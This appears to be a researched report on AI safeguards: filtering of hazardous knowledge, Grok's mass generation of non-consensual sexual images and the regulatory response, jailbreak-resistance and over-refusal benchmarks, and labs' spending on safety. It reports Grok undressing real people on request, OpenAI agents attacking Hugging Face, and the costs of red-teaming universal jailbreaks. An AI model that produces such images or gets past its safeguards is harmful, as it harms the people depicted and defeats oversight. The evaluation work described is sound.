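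On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro, the version prepared for release, scored 81.0%. A similar version without the knowledge removal scored 90.5%. Outsiders haven't verified either figure. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. The removal therefore undid only part of the increase in hacking ability, leaving the new model more dangerous in this respect than the previous one.

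That is consistent with the company's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit moves whenever another developer advances that frontier, so it allows the same gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Moonshot may soon face firmer limits. The week before its announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, although President Xi Jinping had urged the industry in July to encourage open-source development.

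### Documents that the user supplies

Filtering facts out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using them when they appear in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the summary, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

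The danger depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker could read an easily found paper without a model. But a novice who can't follow the paper would still benefit from having a model explain it, and that benefit grows as models reason better. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks developers of open models should invest heavily in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material, though he believes nobody yet knows how to do this.

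Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and some are easier to manipulate than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is because insulting someone requires no precise facts, while a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents, which a developer can find and remove.

### The cost to legitimate science

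Documents that teach a dangerous technique often teach useful science too. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, which introduces the two companies' joint research, notes that a model can't learn biology without some exposure to virology. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a word list that included "pathogen" and removed about one document in twelve. *Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of capability outside biology, but acknowledges that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering too aggressively hurt performance most in chemistry and biology.

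Developers of specialised biology models have accepted this trade-off. They trained Evo 2, a DNA model, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open, a protein model, without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had yet established how well this protection survives retraining. Regardless, the filtering makes the models less useful to scientists studying viruses.

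A vaccine laboratory could restore the removed knowledge it needs by training an open model on its own papers. An attacker would do much the same, so a technique like Glarou and Jaggi's, which makes relearning more than 20 times as expensive, raises the cost for both. Companies with closed models could avoid this problem by keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for vetted users, or by training one version with the knowledge and another without it. A developer that publishes its weights can't limit the knowledge to vetted users, because everyone downloads the same file.

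## Grok: personal data and sexual images of real people

DeepSeek says it keeps card numbers and identification details out of its training data, so its models can't repeat them. But a model can also find personal details online or work them out from clues. An image model can harm someone who isn't in its training data, because the user supplies the photograph. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Researchers estimated that there were millions of these images.

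### How models get hold of personal data

During pretraining, a model can learn to predict a passage well by memorising it. It can memorise a phone number that appears on many web pages without anyone intending it to, and the right prompt may make it reproduce the number exactly.

A model that can search the web can compile personal information about someone without having memorised it. It can combine an employer from one page, a neighbourhood from another and a photograph of a house from a third in seconds, even if each page is harmless by itself.

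Models that process images can recognise faces because they learn from photographs with captions. The research group AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to analyse pictures made by Grok, and Gemini identified more than 350 well-known people, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Gemini might do much worse with people who are not well known, because they appear in fewer captioned photographs.

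Developers use both removal and withholding to protect personal data. DeepSeek's filter is a form of removal, and it only affects what a model learns in training. OpenAI's policy forbids its models to help locate or disclose other people's private data, which can include data a model finds online. But OpenAI's safe completions are less useful here than for dangerous skills, because a model can describe car theft in general terms but can't do the same with someone's home address. It can only withhold the address and perhaps suggest another way to reach the person, such as through an employer.

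An image tool that has learned to draw bodies and alter photographs can make a sexual image of someone from a single picture, even if that person's data was kept out of training. To prevent this, a developer can keep nude images out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or check requests and finished pictures.

### What Grok produced

Grok is available as a standalone service and through an account on X, Musk's social network. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users could give the chatbot a photo of a real person and a few words of instruction. People used it to make images of children undressed and in sexualised positions.

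The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge in sexualised images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, the article reports that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days (more than two every second).

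*EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders' systems under DSA* (The News International, 2026) reports a higher CCDH estimate of about three million sexualised images of women and children. The group found that about 65% of the images were sexualised. If both figures describe the same set of images, Grok made about 4.6 million in total. Vergnolle, citing CCDH, says that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse material, which would be about 0.8% of the three million.

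AI Forensics worked from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure relies on Gemini's age estimates and includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Only the last two days of the sample fall within the flood that The Decoder describes. Either people were already using Grok this way before Musk's post, or most of the sampled pictures come from those two days.

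The researchers' categories don't match legal ones. A picture of someone in a bikini counts as minimal attire but may be lawful. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says only that the images may amount to intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material. The number of illegal images is therefore much less certain than the number of sexualised ones.

### What xAI restricted

X first responded by warning users through its safety account in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But when a tool makes two such images a second, a company can't punish many users before the pictures spread, and punishment comes too late to protect the people in them.

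X restricted the feature on 8 January, but apparently left it open to paying users. Four days later the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, complained that Grok still allowed such images for people willing to pay, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI Watchdog*. X soon announced further measures to stop users from editing photos into explicit images. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. xAI also blocked users of the standalone Grok service from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

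These restrictions didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content. Some of those images may have been older than the restrictions, in which case the company had left them up for months.

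By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had added limits for the UK. People with UK internet addresses could no longer use standalone Grok's image tool to make, view or share pornographic content. Its companion chatbots, such as "Ani", could no longer have sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom says these changes followed its discussions with the company. Because the limits depend on a user's location, they seem to be more a response to one country's regulator than a new standard for the product.

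### A gap of choice

Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. In another post, he wrote that "real fascism" was arresting thousands of people for what they post on social media. British opposition leaders also opposed banning X, citing free speech. That is a serious objection to blocking a whole social network, which would cut off a great deal of lawful speech, but a much weaker one to limiting a single image tool, since X's users could still post their opinions.

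A company can have legitimate reasons to offer a permissive image tool. Adults can consent to erotic pictures of themselves, and Vergnolle cites a press release that presented Grok's "spicy mode" for video as expanding creative freedom. A company can also lose customers if its limits are strict, which may have happened to OpenAI when less restricted rivals overtook DALL·E 2.

None of this explains why Grok undressed strangers on request, because developers already had ways to prevent it. OpenAI had restricted its image generator years earlier, and xAI had put filters against weapons requests on Grok 4. xAI then restricted much of the image editing within about two weeks of the flood of images. Governments had increased their pressure on the company in that time, though the technology can hardly have changed.

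The later failures could mean that the problem is harder than this suggests. Some requests are hard to judge because a model can't verify whether a user owns a photo or has permission to alter it. But the requests in Reuters' tests were the easiest kind to refuse, because the users said that the subjects had not consented.

The company also seems to have put few people on the problem. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. One good classifier can protect all of them, but a team that small would struggle to build and test safeguards for text, images and video at once.

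X should have considered these risks before the sexual images spread widely, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify the risks of their services and act to reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence that the company neglected safeguards is stronger than the evidence about its motives. She supports the point about market value by linking to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, but this is unproven. She also cites a lawsuit alleging that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

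### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture posted on X like any other post, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). X therefore has to assess the risk of illegal images, take steps to keep people from seeing them, and remove them quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

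The Act applies much less clearly to chatbots. Ofcom says gaps in the law kept it from investigating the creation of illegal images on standalone Grok. An image that someone makes there and never posts can fall outside the rules, even though the same model would produce it.

In its October update, Ofcom said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom had also found that some X accounts could be used to view pornography without an age check, which X has since fixed. Ofcom then narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting. In January it had also planned to examine whether X had taken into account the need to protect users from breaches of privacy law, but it didn't mention this duty in October.

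The European Commission opened its own investigation under the DSA on 26 January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand. The Commission had fined X €120 million the previous month over other matters, including misleading verification badges. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome of the Grok investigation on 3 December 2026.

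Authorities in California and the UK's data protection regulator also opened inquiries. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, temporarily blocking access within days.

### What the EU now bans

Until December 2026, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). The DSA covers only online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the DSA applied to Grok on X, but not necessarily to a separate "nudify" app.

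An amendment to the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers the AI systems themselves. It bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. A company may not put a system on the market if making such images is its purpose. Nor may it do so if two conditions both hold:

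- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

The ban on use covers only "deployers" who use a system to make such images. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity.

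The law requires companies to suppress this ability but not to remove it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which give the legislature's reasons and aren't binding on their own, explain that companies may still develop the technical ability to make images. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. When one company develops a better safeguard, its competitors may therefore have to improve theirs. Without such a rule, competition can lead companies to weaken their safeguards.

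The version of Grok available in early January would probably have broken the ban if it made realistic images that exposed people's intimate parts. But many of the pictures that caused the outrage were less explicit, and the ban treats those differently. The table shows how the ban applies to pictures of real adults who haven't consented.

| Type of picture | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Realistic picture that exposes intimate parts | Yes |
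| Realistic picture of sexually explicit activity | Yes |
| Realistic picture in a bikini that covers intimate parts | No |
| Cartoonish or physically impossible body | No |
| Edit of an intimate picture that neither increases exposure nor changes any sexual activity | No |

UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays Politico's reporting, mentions fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban, which lawmakers introduced after the Grok scandal, might not cover such pictures. The block that xAI put on its standalone service in January covers images of real people in bikinis, so it goes further than the new law in this respect.

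The law is also less demanding for open-weight models. A company must consider how people might get around its safeguards without significant technical modification, and its duties over later misuse depend partly on how it released the model. Retraining an image model to remove its safeguards may well count as a significant modification. Such retraining can be cheap, and the ban on use doesn't cover purely personal activity, so the ban may do little to stop a skilled user from making the images privately, though criminal law may still forbid it.

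Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, but UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators and that eleven countries had only temporary ones. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the EU's ten most popular nudify sites were still online on the ban's first day. That day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

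### Why privacy is hard to measure

Developers have no test of privacy as widely accepted as WMDP is for hazardous knowledge. WMDP can use thousands of multiple-choice questions because the right answer to a question about viral vectors is the same whoever asks. With personal data, the same kind of answer can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whose data it is and who asks. A plumber wants strangers to have his phone number, but a woman may be hiding from a violent former partner. A stalker could ask for her address in the same words as an old friend or a court official.

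Images raise the same problem, because a classifier can estimate whether a picture shows a naked body but not whether the person agreed to it. Under the recitals, a service designed to make intimate images should therefore collect proof of consent. The recitals also allow uses such as medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms, so a safeguard that blocked every image of a naked body would sometimes block lawful requests.

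Realistic tests are also hard to build. A test that uses real people's private details exposes those people, but a model can't have memorised anything about invented people, and a web search finds nothing about them. Tests on celebrities avoid both problems, but much of a celebrity's life is already public.

Privacy harms also tend to affect one person at a time. The thresholds at which OpenAI and Anthropic add their strongest safeguards cover large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so disclosing one person's address would never cross them, even if that person were seriously harmed as a result.

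Because the Grok pictures appeared publicly on X, outside researchers could sample them to measure the episode. But when a chatbot gives a stalker someone's address in a private conversation, usually only the stalker and the company can see the exchange, and that person may never learn of it.

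## Do refusals keep up with capability gains? Independent tests

Outsiders could count the Grok pictures because they appeared on a public network. Most safeguards work in private conversations, where researchers can judge them only by posing as attackers. Several groups now do this regularly and publish their results, which let us compare the strength of safeguards with the growth in capabilities without knowing what a company spent on either.

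### How fast capability is growing

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The points have no natural unit, so the rise can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage. The scale has no upper limit, so a model can always score higher by solving problems that earlier models couldn't. Most of those problems are harmless, so the index reflects dangerous abilities only indirectly.

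The UK's AI Security Institute measures one of those abilities, hacking, directly. It gives models cyber tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In early 2023, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that take an expert more than an hour, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled every eight months or faster.

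A year later, two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest hacking test. The institute had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved the test in every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

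The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures ability alone.

### One score for refusals and over-refusals

On 1 December 2026, the day the institute published that result, a company that compares AI models launched a score for the safeguards themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that the company developed:

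- FORTRESS-AA, which covers national security and public safety
- CyberSecEval-AA, which covers help with cyberattacks
- Iris Safety-AA, another public safety test
- OR-Bench-AA, which covers over-refusal
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold against common jailbreaks

The original *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) shows why a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Experts wrote 1,010 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each of which was paired with a harmless version. AI graders checked the answers against yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. The risk score measures how much potentially harmful content a model gives, and the over-refusal score measures how often it refuses the harmless versions. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

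| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 |

Across these four models, the safer a model was, the more harmless requests it refused. But the size of this trade-off varied a lot. o1 was somewhat riskier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but refused harmless requests only about a quarter as often. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless request, probably because it seldom refused anything. All four models are now old, so their scores show the trade-off but don't describe today's products.

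If Artificial Analysis had counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would have come first. The company instead combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses (R) with the share of harmless requests that it answers (C). It calls the result a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is:

score = w × R + (1 − w) × C

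Here w, the weight on refusals, is more than one half. The table applies the formula to four made-up models, using w = 2/3 as an example.

| Made-up model | Harmful requests refused (R) | Harmless requests answered (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Refuses too little | 45% | 100% | 63 |
| Balances both well | 90% | 95% | 92 |

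The model that refuses everything scores 67, although it is useless. It beats the model that answers every harmless request and refuses 45% of the harmful ones. A different weight would change these scores, but the model that refuses everything would get more than 50 under any ordinary average that gives refusals more than half the weight. Multiplying the two rates, as OpenAI does with safety and helpfulness in its safe-completion training, would give it zero. Both rates are therefore worth checking alongside the combined score when choosing a model.

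Favouring refusals is easier to defend because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. At launch it covered cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left private data and non-consensual sexual images for later versions. A company could therefore score well even if its image tool undressed people in photos without their consent, as Grok did.

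Anthropic argued in November 2026 that a model could refuse every question about suicide and do well on a refusal test, yet still fail people who needed support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that an appropriate response in sensitive areas "is rarely a flat refusal". Anthropic also warned that single-prompt tests miss users who work towards dangerous information over several messages. Anthropic has an interest in how others score its models, but its suicide example is valid regardless.

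Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, where classifiers may block an answer that the model would have given. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers. Each setup copies what a motivated attacker would face, so the comparison is fair as a guide to misuse. It is less fair as a measure of how well developers trained their models, because a closed model with weak refusal training can still score well if it has a good filter. The results are also a poor guide to how safe an open model is behind a company's guardrails, which restored much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score in Concordia AI's tests.

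NVIDIA and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis draw up the index's list of risks, and 24 other organisations gave support, including CrowdStrike, Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI. The partners also helped decide which harms to put first. Some partners sell AI models or security products, so they have a stake in what the index counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not partners, so the developers of the best-known closed models at least did not help design a test of their own models.

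Artificial Analysis also plots each model's safety score against its Intelligence Index, which covers knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If the more intelligent models were also safer, intelligence could be making them refuse more reliably. Their developers could also be spending more on safeguards, since the companies with the most capable models tend to have the most money for classifiers and testing. To separate the two explanations, the plot would have to include capable models whose developers neglected safeguards.

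### What it takes to break a safeguard

The AI Security Institute searches for universal jailbreaks, and by the end of 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Since the institute always succeeded, it compares models by how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives several of these times. The table combines them with those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

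| What the institute compared | Faster attack | Slower attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the newer model took about 40 times as long to break. Experts broke the older one with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. This is real progress, though the comparison covers only two models and, as Davies acknowledges, time is a rough measure. The 40-fold figure may understate the improvement, because the institute's attackers had six more months of practice when they tested the newer model. A novice would presumably need far longer than the seven hours the experts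 took.

The other two comparisons show that this progress covers little of the market. A company can build a classifier for biological weapons and leave the same model almost as easy to misuse for other purposes as before, partly because some subjects have fewer harmless uses, so the company can block more requests about them without annoying customers. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

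In July 2026, FAR.AI, the group that compared models before and after their safeguards, found an even wider gap between companies (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It ran the same 1,500 attacks, all based on publicly documented methods, against four leading models. The attacks covered weapons and cybersecurity, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

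| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two lower figures are what FAR.AI's researchers spent to get a working attack. The $14,200 is what they spent without finding one, so the true cost could be much higher. Their failure doesn't show that either model is unbreakable. The AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a short test, and a serious attacker would also try unpublished methods.

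Still, the poor results are hard to excuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a minimum standard that relies only on defences other developers already use, so xAI and Google didn't need a scientific breakthrough to meet it. Blocked users can also turn to another model, as some of Claude's did, so the capable model with the weakest defences matters more than the average.

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%.

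Even these small percentages matter because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. At 6.2%, it would take 11. Real attempts aren't independent, since a company may ban the account and some questions are harder than others. A novice would also need a universal jailbreak, which is much more than one success.

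Gray Swan's business gives some reason for caution, because the company does private testing for AI developers and created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own models. But Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL also had the worst result in a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November. Participants succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of the 24 models.

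### Safetywashing

If safeguards got stronger simply because models got smarter, developers could claim progress on safety without working on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) names that kind of claim in its title and defines the term as misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

To find out which safety benchmarks made this possible, they collected the results of dozens of models. They gave each model a score for general ability, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with general ability. A correlation near 1 means the benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a test of general ability, so a developer could climb the safety ranking by training a larger model. If the correlation is near 0, the benchmark measures something other than general ability.

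Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general ability and the computing power used in training. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model with more factual knowledge makes fewer such mistakes, whether or not its developer has worked on honesty. Results on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model behaves unethically in text-based games, did not rise with ability in the same way. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous because they had more of that knowledge.

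Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can separate from general progress. A benchmark like TruthfulQA still has value, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. But a better score on it is poor evidence that a company put any effort into safety.

The AI Security Institute later tested whether resistance to attack has the same problem. It ran a competition with Gray Swan in which people attacked a range of models, then compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but in a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPQA is an imperfect measure of ability, as Davies notes, and the models predate the big advances of 2026.

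The institute attributes most of the differences to the effort and resources companies put into their defences. Its own tests support this. One model takes five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects, a gap that a classifier built for biology would explain but a general rise in intelligence wouldn't. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the classifier guarding it hasn't improved.

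So a good result against jailbreaks is better evidence of work on safety than a good result on TruthfulQA. It also means that refusals won't keep up with capability unless companies keep working on them. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether gains in capability have brought comparable gains in safety.

### One scale has a ceiling

A refusal rate can't go above 100%, and on simple tests many models are already close. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists two well-known tests, HarmBench and XSTest, as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the better models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* covers 81 models and 400 harmful requests, which the testers made directly, without jailbreaks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* also covers 81 models, using the set of harmless lookalikes that Kim and Kim used. A developer whose model moves from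 98% to 99% on such a test seems to have little left to improve.

Meanwhile, the help that each failure gives an attacker can keep growing. The total depends on three things:

help to attackers = harmful requests × failure rate × help per answer

In a hypothetical example, attackers send 10,000 harmful requests to each of three successive models. Each model answers half as many requests as the one before, but each answer is five times as useful.

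| Model | Requests refused | Answers that get through | Help per answer | Total help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 98% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Middle | 99% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Newest | 99.5% | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |

This developer's refusal rate rises with each model, yet attackers get more than six times as much help from the newest model as from the oldest. To keep the total at 200, the newest model would have to refuse 99.92% of requests, letting only eight answers through. Few tests contain enough prompts to tell 99.92% from 99.5%.

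Help doesn't add up this simply in practice. Fifty good answers about fifty different weapons may be useless to someone who needs every step for one of them. An answer adds little if the attacker could get it from another model, and defenders also benefit from better models. Still, if failures become more useful to attackers, a constant failure rate means growing danger, and even a falling rate may not fall fast enough to prevent that.

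FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* compares models with their safeguards in place and removed, and reports that the difference in dangerous capability often widens as models get larger. In the institute's laboratory studies, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

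Measuring the time or money an attacker needs avoids the ceiling, because both can keep rising. By that measure, the best safeguards against biological misuse improved 40-fold in six months, while the length of hacking tasks that models could complete took about eight months to double. These figures cover different subjects and use different units, so they don't show that safeguards are improving faster than capabilities. An attacker also needs to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then use the model until the company notices.

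The institute doesn't expect safeguards to work forever. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so someone will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards. The institute thinks strong safeguards on the best models create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the ability cheaply. For hacking, that time may be short, because open-weight models are so close behind closed ones.

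Weak safeguards on a leading model would remove even that delay. Suppose a developer released a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability and safeguards no stronger than Grok 4.5's. At the prices FAR.AI and the institute recorded, an attacker would pay about $58 to find a way past the safeguards, then $168 for a typical run against a network like Zero Energy.

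## What share of staff and compute goes to safety

Researchers can test how well a safeguard works by measuring how difficult it is to jailbreak. A company's investment in its safeguards is harder to measure, because developers publish little about their payrolls or how they use their chips. A few partial figures have come out since 2023, but nearly all of them cover safety work as a whole, not just the suppression of dangerous capabilities.

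### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

The most detailed figure on compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development in one week, 13–20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as examples of safety work.

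Some research advances both safety and capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally, and so calls the 6% safety share conservative. But Anthropic itself decided whether each of the other mixed projects leaned toward safety or capability.

Safety accounted for about 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI. If the total includes that research, safety received less than 6% of the remaining compute. Safety researchers may hand more of their experiments to Claude than their colleagues do.

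The estimate covers only one week, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so the share may depend heavily on whether one was under way. The estimate is also limited to research, so the 6% presumably excludes the compute for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which run whenever customers use Claude. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on human experts than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

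Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would show whether July was typical. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures.

### Two percentages from OpenAI

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had shifted 5–10% of its compute to safety. That is the amount moved, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a total share. A company that raised safety's share of compute from 2% to 10% and one that raised it from 20% to 28% would both have shifted 8% of their compute.

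Moving compute to safety means taking it from something else, and OpenAI's researchers already compete for it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that they apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers outside its language-model work often got too little compute or none. Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research, saying it still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment.

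OpenAI's other percentage concerns the monitoring it expanded after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

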